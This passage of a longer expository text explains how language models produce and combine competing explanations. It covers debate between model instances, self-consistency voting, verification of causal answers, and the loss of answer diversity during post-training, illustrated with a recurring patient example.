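In Lee and colleagues' own method, Mixture of Concepts, the model first lists several simple concepts that might help, such as "arithmetic operations" or "counting", and then receives each one as a hint in a separate request. The concepts rarely repeat because the model can see the earlier ones while it writes the next. In one puzzle, where the rule was to return the length of a list, the model found the rule with the counting hint but not with the arithmetic hint.

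With eight hypotheses per puzzle, the method raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 5.0 percentage points across four models. The average number of distinct hypotheses rose only from 4.58 to 5.58 out of eight for Llama 3.1 70B, and by smaller amounts for the others. Variety seems to explain the gain, since the method did not consistently help when the model produced only one hypothesis. With the hints, GPT-4o-mini solved two puzzles within 64 attempts that it had failed to solve in more than 500 independent attempts.

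These hypotheses are closer to rival causal models than differently worded answers are, because each program determines an output for any input. But the puzzles are easier than Cheryl's problem, because their examples can eliminate bad hypotheses, while Cheryl's record can't eliminate either of her explanations. A script can run every hypothesis on the given examples and discard those that fail, so a bad one wastes only computing time.

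### Thirty-eight prompts on 100 forecasting questions

Forecasts of real events have no such filter, and clever prompts lose most of their benefit there. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. It tested four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B) on 100 yes-or-no questions about subjects such as elections, economics and conflict. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. Several of the prompts asked for more than one view.

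| Prompt | Instruction | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pros and cons | List reasons for and against first | −0.009 |
| Premortem | Imagine that the event happened, then that it didn't, and explain each | −0.008 |
| Simulated debate | Write a three-turn debate and assess the arguments | −0.003 |
| Superforecaster persona | Answer as a highly accurate forecaster | −0.001 |
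| Simulated dialogue | Let Alex argue yes and Morgan argue no | +0.009 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | Give five candidate answers, assess them and pick the best | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and between models, no prompt reliably beat the plain one. The "propose, evaluate, select" prompt and a prompt for explicit Bayesian updating were reliably worse, and the Bayesian prompt raised the score by 0.030 (higher is worse). In a simpler analysis, three prompts did better than the plain one, but none of them calls for competing views. In two, the model is asked how often similar events happen, and in the third it is asked for a general principle to guide the forecast.

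The worst prompt is also the one most like the usual advice to generate several ideas and choose among them. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to propose and evaluate candidates in a single response. Choosing one candidate can itself reduce accuracy. Suppose a chatbot considers Cheryl's two explanations equally likely on a day when the coin makes her eat a banana. One predicts a migraine with probability 0.26 and the other with probability 0.65. By the chatbot's own beliefs, reporting the average, 0.455, has an expected Brier score of 0.248, and picking either explanation's figure worsens it to 0.286. The worst prompt pushed forecasts further from 50 percent than the plain request did. But "think step by step" pushed them almost as far without harming accuracy, so more extreme forecasts can't fully explain the worst prompt's results.

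A second study combined the more promising prompts, added others from published work and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools, and included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. None of the 18 prompts reliably improved the forecasts. Experienced forecasters had written one of them to make the model consider how the odds would change if certain related statements were true, and this prompt made the forecasts worse in the main analysis.

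The test could easily have missed an improvement of 0.01, because the standard error of each estimate was about 0.005. Newer models may also respond differently. The study scored only the final probability, so a prompt could have produced two good causal models without improving the score.

### Debate between instances of a model

When a model gives a single response, it has to argue both sides in the same chain of thought. In a debate, several instances of a model answer separately, then each reads the others' answers and reasoning and gives an updated answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer is chosen. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, prompted each model to treat the other responses as "additional advice". Such instructions don't assign any participant to defend an unpopular explanation.

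Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain assumptions, this kind of discussion does not bring participants closer to the truth on average. In their mathematical model, each participant assigns a weight to every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Reading an answer adds 1 to the weight the reader assigns it.

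Suppose a participant has total weight A, of which a share p is on the right answer. It reads n answers, including its own, from participants whose average share on the right answer is m. It can expect nm of those answers to be right, so its expected share after the round is

(Ap + nm) / (A + n).

If m equals p, this simplifies to p. The theorem requires this equality, which means that a participant's belief in the right answer must equal the average belief of those it listens to. Identical instances that all read one another's responses meet this condition.

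For example, suppose three instances each put weight 2 on the deficiency and 3 on bananas, so each one's belief in the deficiency is 0.4. After an instance reads all three answers, its belief will be 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 or 0.625, depending on how many named the deficiency. The average of these values, weighted by how likely each is, is still 0.4. A debate may well end in near-unanimity, but the agreement is no more likely to be right than the initial beliefs were.

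Hu and colleagues reached a more favourable result in 2025. According to Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Hu and colleagues treat each response as evidence about a hidden concept, such as the true cause, and assume that responses are independent given that concept. They also assume a "correct seed", which is at least one initial response that fits the true concept better than any other concept. Such a response makes a correct answer more likely in the next round. Under some further conditions, debate gives the right answer more often than a majority vote on the initial answers.

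The theorem by Choi and colleagues assumes that every answer counts once, whatever the reasoning behind it, and that the participants start out alike. The theorem by Hu and colleagues assumes that the content of a response matters and that at least one participant starts with something informative. Suppose four instances blame bananas and a fifth points out that Cheryl's potassium was already low before breakfast. Under the first theorem's assumptions the count is four to one, but under the second's the fifth response can carry more weight, because that response would be surprising if bananas were causing the deficiency. Yoa and colleagues conclude that the two results are compatible and describe different situations.

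That reconciliation is sound, but it doesn't show that the favourable situation is common. Instances of one model have learned the same things and tend to make the same mistakes, which casts doubt on the independence assumption. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) similarly distinguishes between debate among diverse responses, which can strengthen correct hypotheses, and debate among correlated ones, which can entrench shared misconceptions.

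### Experiments in which debate lowered accuracy

Choi and colleagues tested five instances of each of two small models on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a vote on the initial answers was right 76.9% of the time on average, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate and 72.1% for a single instance. The order was the same with Llama 3.1 8B. Debate reduced accuracy most in arithmetic, where Qwen scored 99% with a vote, 76% after two rounds of debate in which every instance read all the others' answers, and 67% after three rounds.

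Giving the instances expert roles did not change the results much. On professional medicine questions, a group that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% after debate and 82.4% by voting, a small gain that might reflect useful differences between the roles. On school mathematics, a group that included a mathematician and a lawyer scored 93.7% by voting and at most 89.0% after debate.

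Wynn and colleagues tested debate in ten groups of three models, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which differ in ability. Compared with a vote before any discussion, two rounds of debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on a broad test of academic knowledge and in four on school mathematics. The largest drop was from 40% to 28% on the academic test, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral instances. Many of the other declines were small enough to be chance, but the common-sense results were consistent across groups. The researchers found that models often gave up a right answer for a wrong one after reading the others' reasoning, and tended to agree rather than challenge a flawed argument.

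Debate can eliminate the variety of explanations that was the reason to use it. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that when panels of language models act as judges, one round of discussion removes the disagreement that a later check would rely on.

Yoa and colleagues hold a discussion only when it seems likely to help. One model instance first answers alone. If its token probabilities indicate low confidence, it consults other instances one at a time, starting with a critic. This uses much less computation than full debate and, in their experiments, roughly matches its accuracy. But low confidence is a poor trigger for catching premature commitment, because a model that is confidently wrong would never consult the critic.

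### When a prompt is enough

Prompting works best when the model can already produce the missing explanation and bad explanations can be ruled out by a check outside the conversation. Lee and colleagues' puzzles use worked examples as the check, and CAMO uses a simulator. A programmer hunting a bug can check each suspected cause by changing the code and seeing whether the fault goes away. For Cheryl, a prompt that yields both explanations and the coin toss is good enough, even if the chatbot poorly estimates the support for each explanation.

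Without an outside check, the same prompts can produce several voices that all rely on one causal model. Cheryl can check for this by asking each "expert" or debater how likely a migraine is on days when a coin flip makes her skip the banana. If the neurologist and the dietitian both answer 12 percent, they probably share one explanation, however different their replies sound. If one answers 12 percent and the other 26, she should ask which causal arrow they disagree about, because a model can also give different numbers without using different causes.

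Agreement is also easy to misread. *TRACE* (2026) argues that a debate among copies of one model approximates a single model, and that adding a participant helps only to the extent that it is independent of the others. This argument rests on a modelling assumption, as *TRACE* acknowledges, but it fits the experiments. If five copies agree about the bananas, their answers shouldn't be counted as five independent pieces of evidence. Using different underlying models should provide more independence than giving copies of one model different job titles, but Wynn and colleagues' mixed groups show that discussion can undo this advantage. Cheryl would do better to question the models separately and keep their first answers until she has some coin tosses to compare them with.

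## Sampling many chains of thought and voting on the answer

Self-consistency, which samples many chains of thought and returns the most common answer, works with almost any language model and needs no further training. But it discards all the other answers. If a chatbot attributes Cheryl's migraines to bananas in nine samples out of ten and to a potassium deficiency in the tenth, it gives her only the banana explanation.

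### How the vote works

Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They gave a model a few worked examples and a question, then sampled 40 chains of thought, choosing each token with some randomness. A program extracted the final answer from each chain and returned the most common one. Only the answers count, so a careful chain and a careless one have equal weight if they reach the same answer.

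One test question describes a 60-mile bike trip with one stop after 20 miles and a second 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM model always chose the most probable next token, it ignored the second stop and answered 40. Of two sampled chains that reached the right answer, 25, one subtracted both distances from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45.

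Wang and colleagues hypothesized that chains with correct reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken chains go wrong in different ways. Consistent with this, voting raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The hypothesis can fail, and the vote then makes matters worse. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the exact condition in terms of a vote margin, which is the probability that one sample gives the right answer minus the probability that it gives the most common wrong answer:

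margin = p(right answer) − p(most common wrong answer).

A large enough vote is almost certain to be right if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative.

Suppose a single sample is right 40 percent of the time. If the other 60 percent is spread evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer leads each of them by 30 points, and voting helps a great deal. If all 60 percent falls on one wrong answer, the right answer trails it by 20 points, and a vote among nine samples is right only 27 percent of the time. The accuracy of a single sample is the same in both cases, so whether voting helps depends on how much the wrong answers agree.

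### Smaller gains in stronger models

By 2025, models made few errors on the kinds of problems that had made self-consistency popular. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models with up to 20 samples per question. On questions that require facts from several documents, using 20 samples raised the smaller model's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or one question out of 250. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.6% with 15, at about 15 times the cost.

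Loo concludes that developers should save the technique for problems a model cannot reliably solve in one attempt. That is a sensible way to limit computation, but the small gains don't show that voting works less well in stronger models, since going from 98% to 99.6% removes four fifths of the errors. Loo also had a second model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly with more than 15 samples. Loo attributes this to stray wrong answers, but with so few questions the decline could be chance.

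Voting on every question is also wasteful in very small models. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models with half a billion and one billion parameters. They calculated the results of an ideal rule that uses the correct answers to decide, for each question, whether to take a vote of five. In all 12 comparisons, this rule was more accurate than always voting, and it used 23 to 30% as much computation. These results are only an upper limit, because the rule requires knowing the answers in advance.

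### How often wrong answers coincide

The collision index measures how much a model's wrong answers agree. It is the probability that two wrong samples for the same problem, chosen at random, give the same answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, defines it for a problem with n wrong samples, of which nₐ give the particular answer a:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1).

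Suppose five samples are wrong, three with the answer 12 and two with the answer 15. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to pick one wrong sample and then another. Both answers are 12 in 3 × 2 = 6 of these and 15 in 2 × 1 = 2, so the index is 8/20, or 0.4. It would be 1 if all five answers were the same and 0 if all five were different.

Althoubi used the index to measure whether reasoning makes errors more alike. Althoubi tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, on five benchmarks, taking eight samples per problem. Users can switch Qwen3's extended reasoning on or off without changing the parameters, so the same model can be compared with and without reasoning. Two different models would usually differ in size and training data too.

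| Collision index | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects, ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

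In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. If reasoning made no difference, the chance of all ten results going this way would be about 1 in 1,000, although the comparisons are not fully independent because they involve only two models and the same five benchmarks. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave 522 distinct answers without reasoning and 339 with it.

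A model makes fewer errors when it reasons, so its remaining errors come from a different and probably harder set of problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode, with and without reasoning. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems. In the other nine, errors still coincided more often when reasoning was on.

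Reasoning makes errors more similar, which should make voting less useful, but it also leaves fewer problems on which voting could go wrong. Althoubi counts a problem as at risk if fewer than half of its samples are right. On average, 36.9% of problems were at risk with reasoning off and 13.6% with reasoning on. The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500, where going from one sample to eight closed a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy across all eight models, whether or not they reasoned. On the other four benchmarks, the reasoning models closed more of the gap than the others (16% against 9%).

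The harm from similar errors should be clearest on the at-risk problems, where the vote was right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

Giving more weight to confident samples did not help. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods, using signals such as the length of the reasoning and the probability of the answer's tokens, on every model and benchmark. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote, mostly because the weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

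The study measured the variety of answers but did not directly measure the variety of causal models. Two samples that give the same wrong number may have reached it by different mistakes.

### Worse on most questions, better on average

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting backfires on a question, meaning that a vote among 64 samples is less likely to be right than a single sample. Bahuguna tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

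| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowers accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy of a vote among 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |

Voting can hurt on most questions and still raise the average if the gains on the other questions are larger. For example, suppose a single sample is right 10, 20 and 60 percent of the time on three questions, and a wrong answer is the most common one on the first two. Single samples average 30 percent. A vote over many samples is almost always wrong on the first two questions and almost always right on the third, so it averages about 33 percent.

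Voting does less harm than the word "backfire" suggests for someone who wants only one answer. On most of these questions the model was already more likely to be wrong than right, and voting removed its occasional correct answers. The loss matters more to someone who wants to see the alternatives, because the vote discarded a right answer that was among the samples.

It is hard to use voting only where it helps, because the samples give little sign of which questions those are. Bahuguna tried accepting the leading answer if it won at least three quarters of the first eight samples, and otherwise taking all 64. This used about a third fewer samples but left accuracy almost unchanged. When at least three quarters of all the samples agreed, Qwen's leading answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

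Samples that disagreed with the majority also gave their answers very high probability. In half of the questions, Qwen's typical dissenting sample favored its answer over the next most likely option by at least 780 million to one. The reasoning apparently determines the answer before the model writes it, so the probability of the answer's token is little help in deciding which sample to trust.

These percentages don't carry over to current frontier models. The models tested have 7 and 8 billion parameters, neither was trained for extended reasoning, and Llama scored close to chance. A model that answers most GPQA questions correctly has far fewer questions on which a wrong answer could get the most votes. Even in the 8B version of Qwen3, switching on reasoning cut the share of at-risk GPQA questions from 47.0% to 33.9% in Althoubi's tests. Bahuguna also tried to test three reasoning models,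 but one was unavailable and the other two often used up their token limits before answering. The arithmetic of the vote margin still holds for a model of any size, so when a frontier model's most common answer to a question is wrong, taking more samples will make the vote more likely to pick that answer.

### When several answers are right

Many causal questions have more than one right answer, so votes can be split among the right answers. For example, a question might ask which variables to hold fixed when estimating an effect from observational data. If a potassium deficiency causes both Cheryl's banana eating and her migraines, she should compare days when she ate bananas with days when she didn't but had the same potassium level. A set of variables that makes such a comparison fair is called a valid adjustment set. Larger causal models often have several valid adjustment sets, and any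 of them is a right answer.

*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four valid sets each have a probability of 15 percent and one invalid answer has the other 40 percent. A single sample is right 60 percent of the time, but a vote over many samples almost always picks the invalid answer. The invalid answer would also win against two valid sets with 30 percent each.

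Their alternative, CALVER, checks each sample instead of counting it. The language model writes its answer as a form with six parts, including the causal graph, the question, the proposed variables and the result. Without using the benchmark's answer, a program tests each part against the mathematical rules for causal graphs and returns the first sample with the highest score. In the example above, a perfect checker given eight samples would fail only if all of them were invalid, which has a probability of 0.4⁸, or less than one in a thousand.

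In tests on CLEAR, a benchmark of questions about causal graphs, CALVER chose a valid answer in 42.1% of batches of eight samples. A plain vote, a model trained to score answers, and the language model's stated confidence each reached about 30%, and a language model acting as judge did slightly worse. Split votes were a common problem, with an invalid answer winning outright in 226 of the 576 batches that contained at least one valid answer. In those 576 batches, CALVER corrected 197 of the plain vote's errors and introduced 54 new ones.

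CALVER also improved much more than voting with extra samples. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained to fill in the form, CALVER's accuracy rose from 20.6% with one sample to 57.9% with 32, while voting reached 32.5% with 16 samples and then stopped improving.

The CLEAR results somewhat overstate CALVER's advantage, because the program that chooses the answer and the program that grades it apply the same test to the same graph. They still show that the samples often included a valid answer that voting did not select. A harder test withheld the true graph, so each sample had to build its own from a written description. On descriptions of published causal networks, CALVER still beat voting by 14 to 24 percentage points.

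CALVER can reject an answer that doesn't follow from its own causal graph, but it can't choose between rival graphs, and Cheryl wants to know which graph is right. If the deficiency comes first, holding it fixed is the right way to estimate the effect of bananas. If bananas cause the deficiency, holding it fixed would hide the effect she is trying to measure, and she can validly compare banana days with other days directly. If one sample used the first graph, another used the second, and each chose its variables correctly, CALVER would give both the top score and return whichever came first.

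When a text states the causal relations clearly, Vaidya and colleagues recommend a simpler method, in which a program extracts one graph and solves the question exactly. When extraction produced a usable graph from a clear description, this method was right 93 to 97% of the time, compared with 82 to 84% for CALVER. On loosely written narratives, the two methods did about equally well.

### Reading the solutions instead of counting them

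Few questions come with a ready-made way to check answers, so some researchers train a language model to replace the vote. This aggregator reads a batch of independent solutions and writes one final solution. It can follow a minority of the solutions if their reasoning is better.

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B to read eight solutions to a mathematics problem and give a final answer. The model earned a reward if that answer was right. Training included every batch of solutions in which the most common answer was wrong, and half as many in which it was right. The first kind was meant to teach the model to recognize correct answers that were in the minority. Without the second, easier kind, the model improved much less.

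On the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a single solution was right 35.7% of the time. Voting among eight solutions raised this to 45.9%, and the trained aggregator scored 50.0%. Without training, the same model with the same instructions scored 44.9%, so reading the solutions was not enough to beat the vote. The trained aggregator's advantage was largest on problems where the leading answer had few votes, which is also where it had the most alternatives to compare.

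An aggregator's accuracy depends heavily on the solutions it is given. At least one of the eight solutions was right 61.4% of the time, so the trained aggregator still missed some right answers in its batch. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), two models without special training aggregated their own solutions over several rounds. Their accuracy never exceeded the share of problems for which at least one of four initial solutions was right, which suggests that they could recognise a right answer but could rarely build one from wrong answers. In a later experiment, however, a trained aggregator did exceed that share, averaging 31.5% after three rounds, compared with 27.4% for at least one right answer in four initial attempts.

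Aggarwal and colleagues responded by training one model both to write candidate solutions and to combine them into a final answer. When the model writes a group of solutions, it is rewarded if any of them is right, which encourages variety. When it combines them, it is rewarded only if its final answer is right. After three rounds, the model averaged 34.0% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.5% from training only the combining step. The reward for variety still depends on reaching one known answer, so it doesn't require the solutions to rest on different causal models.

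In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method for choosing among the existing samples could not have corrected most of the errors.

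Ma and Zhang then looked for evidence that would justify overruling the vote. Eight further chains of thought from the same model almost never changed the answer. Having the model write eight programs to calculate the answer, then running them, worked better. Overruling the vote only when at least six programs agreed on a different answer corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no right ones. Adding a second language model could improve a weaker one's results, but the combination was not shown to beat the stronger model alone.

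### What a split among samples can tell a user

Wang and colleagues noticed in 2022 that answers that more samples agreed on were more often right, and suggested that agreement could help a model "know when it doesn't know". Later work supports a much weaker version of this idea. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct vote ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

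GPT-4.1, the largest of the models, gave the most consistent answers across samples but gained little from that consistency. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of GPQA Diamond cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The prompts for this comparison did not ask for a chain of thought. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, asking for one lowered the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

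Agreement among samples is weak evidence that an answer is right, because it can have other causes. The samples can all repeat the same misconception, as debating copies of one model can. They may also share a habit of choosing the option in a certain position, which Ding found explained part of the agreement on GPQA. Shuffling the options tests for this habit, since an answer based on the content should stay the same when the options move.

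Newer models repeat some errors even when questions are changed by much more than shuffling. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, mostly from professional exams. They varied each question, for example by reordering the options, rephrasing or translating it, or adding irrelevant text, and scored how consistent the answers were.

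| | Share of all answers | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High consistency (0.8 or more) | 90% | 6% |
| Low consistency | 10% | 34% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones. But nearly all the answers were consistent, so consistent answers still accounted for 60% of the errors. In almost half of all the errors, the model had given the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Asking a different company's model offered limited protection, because GPT and Claude shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent. Some of that overlap may occur because some questions are hard for both models.

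The size of a majority is therefore a poor guide to the probability that an explanation is true. If bananas are the cause given in six of ten samples and a deficiency in the other four, Cheryl has learned how often this chatbot gives each explanation, but she should not conclude that bananas have a 60 percent chance of being the cause. The split is useful for the content of the minority replies, which a vote would have hidden.

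She should sort the replies by proposed cause before reading the advice. Where the causes differ, she can look for the step where the reasoning diverges and test it, in this case with the blood test before breakfast. If all ten replies give bananas as the cause, an eleventh probably will too, but the blood test is still worth having.

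## How training narrows reasoning, and what keeps it varied

If every reply to Cheryl names her bananas as the cause, the model may never have learned the other explanation, or later training may have suppressed it. A language model that has only been pretrained on large amounts of text usually gives more varied answers than the chatbot developers build from it. Some of this loss of variety, called diversity collapse, is useful because the further training removes wrong answers. On a question like Cheryl's, that training can also remove explanations that the evidence still allows.

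### Why one right answer crowds out the others

Suppose a developer collects thousands of patient records that look exactly like Cheryl's, and later tests reveal what caused each patient's migraines. The cause is a potassium deficiency in 50 percent of cases, poor sleep in 30 percent and bananas in 20 percent. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to read a record and name one cause. The model earns a reward of 1 if the cause is right and 0 if it is wrong.

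A model that names the deficiency every time gets an average reward of 0.5, while one that names each cause as often as it occurs gets only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38. The reward therefore favours a model that never mentions sleep or bananas, although together they account for half the cases. Pretraining does not have this effect, because a model that predicts text scores best when the probability it gives each continuation matches how often that continuation occurs.

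Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, note, the best model under such a penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(average reward ÷ penalty strength).

If the starting model names the three causes equally often and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, the exponentials are about 148, 20 and 7. Dividing each by their sum gives the shares in the second row below.

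| Penalty strength | Deficiency | Poor sleep | Bananas | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The shares at strength 0.5 happen to be close to the true frequencies, but no setting reproduces them exactly, because matching the ratio of deficiency to sleep would take a strength of about 0.39 and matching the ratio of sleep to bananas about 0.25. The penalty preserves variety by keeping the model similar to its starting point, regardless of the evidence for each cause. It also can't add a cause that the starting model never names, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

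Training can drop alternatives even when they are equally good. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, analysed mathematically what happens to two correct solutions under three common training methods. The first, STaR, retrains a model on its own correct solutions. In their analysis, the logarithm of the ratio between the two solutions' probabilities changes at the rate

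(a − b) / c,

where a and b are those probabilities and c is the total probability of all correct solutions. If a is 0.3, b is 0.2 and there are no other correct solutions, the rate is 0.2, so the more common solution pulls further ahead. As the gap grows, so does the rate, until one solution has taken over.

The second method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write a group of attempts at each question. Training raises the probability of attempts that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. Two correct solutions get the same score, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same on average. But each batch is a small random sample, so the model can lose a rare solution by chance. The third method, direct preference optimisation, learns from pairs of responses in which one is preferred. It pushes the probabilities of correct solutions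 towards equality, whether or not the solutions contain different ideas.

The usual remedy, an entropy bonus, rewards a model for spreading probability over many responses, but it too ignores whether those responses differ in meaning. If two of three possible replies to Cheryl blame bananas in different words and the third blames a deficiency, a pure entropy bonus favours giving each reply a third of the probability, so bananas get two thirds. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add a penalty for concentrating probability on similar responses. If the two banana replies count as identical and the deficiency reply as unrelated, that penalty is smallest when each explanation gets half.

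The result then depends on how the developer measures similarity. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar suggest comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning. The two banana replies should have very similar embeddings, but so might Cheryl's chain and fork, because both mention bananas, potassium and migraines. A measure suited to causal models would compare their predictions for a case where a coin toss decides her breakfast.

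### Where the variety disappears

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how varied the answers are from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, sampling 16 answers to each prompt. One measure estimates the effective number of different answers, or modes, which is 1 if all 16 mean the same thing and 16 if they are all unrelated. The average fell from about 3.4 in the pretrained model to about 1.8 in the finished models.

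Different lines of models lost variety at different stages of training. The table shows how much each stage changed variety in meaning, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
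| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the Think line's loss of variety happened while the model was still imitating examples, so rewards cannot explain it. Those examples were about 2.3 million chains of thought written by two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to this narrow source. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety when it learned from a broader set of examples. Because the Think model's variety had already collapsed, comparing the two lines does not isolate the effect of the examples.

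RL-Zero kept most of its variety but learned less than Think. Its versions solved 50 to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think. Reinforcement learning did narrow the answers on tasks where one method dominates, such as GSM8K, where it reduced the Instruct line's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the pretrained model's.

Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone to find out how much of the lost variety was only the removal of mistakes. On mathematics, 57 to 64% of the loss remained. On one programming benchmark, less than 10% remained, so nearly all the lost variety there consisted of errors. They also made the Think models answer without a chain of thought, which lowered accuracy on hard tasks and restored almost none of the variety.

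These figures measure variety in the meaning of final answers, not in their wording or causal content. On story prompts, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think line, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged by wording alone, the model would have seemed more inventive. On contested questions of value, Think lost 78% of its variety in meaning, yet its answers still tended to contradict one another. Two answers can therefore score as similar in meaning and still disagree. This may well be true of "the banana causes the deficiency" and "the deficiency makes her want the banana".

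Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, compared the reasoning itself in models that answer questions about images. When they trained two such models with GRPO, the variety of the reasoning fell sharply within the first 20 steps, before the models had seen much of the data. Later in the study, they showed that this narrowing can hurt performance when a model gets several attempts at a problem. Vision-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning, solved 49.1% of problems on six mathematics benchmarks in one attempt, compared with 40.1% for the model it was built from. With four attempts, the original model solved 56.5% and Vision-R1 solved 52.8%. On geometry problems, Vision-R1 kept setting up equations, while the original model sometimes tested the possible answers instead.

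The narrowing also spreads to questions that have earned the model no reward. Song and colleagues counted the distinct answers that two models gave to mathematics problems during training, and compared these counts with those from the same number of samples from the untrained models. The trained models gave fewer distinct answers even to problems they had never solved. Training on questions with one clear cause might therefore lead a model to propose fewer different explanations for Cheryl's migraines, although nobody has tested this on causal questions.

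In the clearest example, each answer was a claim about an intervention. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-30B propose changes to a program that trains a small language model. An automated system made each change, ran the program and measured the small model's error in predicting text. The reward was 1 divided by that error, or 0 if the modified program failed to run.

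At the start, 51 of the 128 proposals in a round used one of two common ideas, either swapping one standard normalisation step for another or averaging saved copies of the model. After 68 rounds of reinforcement learning, 119 of 128 used one of these ideas. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each round showed no upward trend.

The reward explains much of this. The unmodified program had an error of 3.255, so a safe change that matched it would get a reward of 0.307. The best recipe from a separate search, which used a stronger model, reduced the error to 3.141 and would get 0.318. If a change that good failed to run even 4 percent of the time, its average reward would be lower than the safe one's. Si and colleagues tried a penalty for similar proposals, but they saw no clear gain in the first rounds and stopped early, so their result is weak evidence about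 whether such a penalty could work.

### Rewarding answers the model has rarely given

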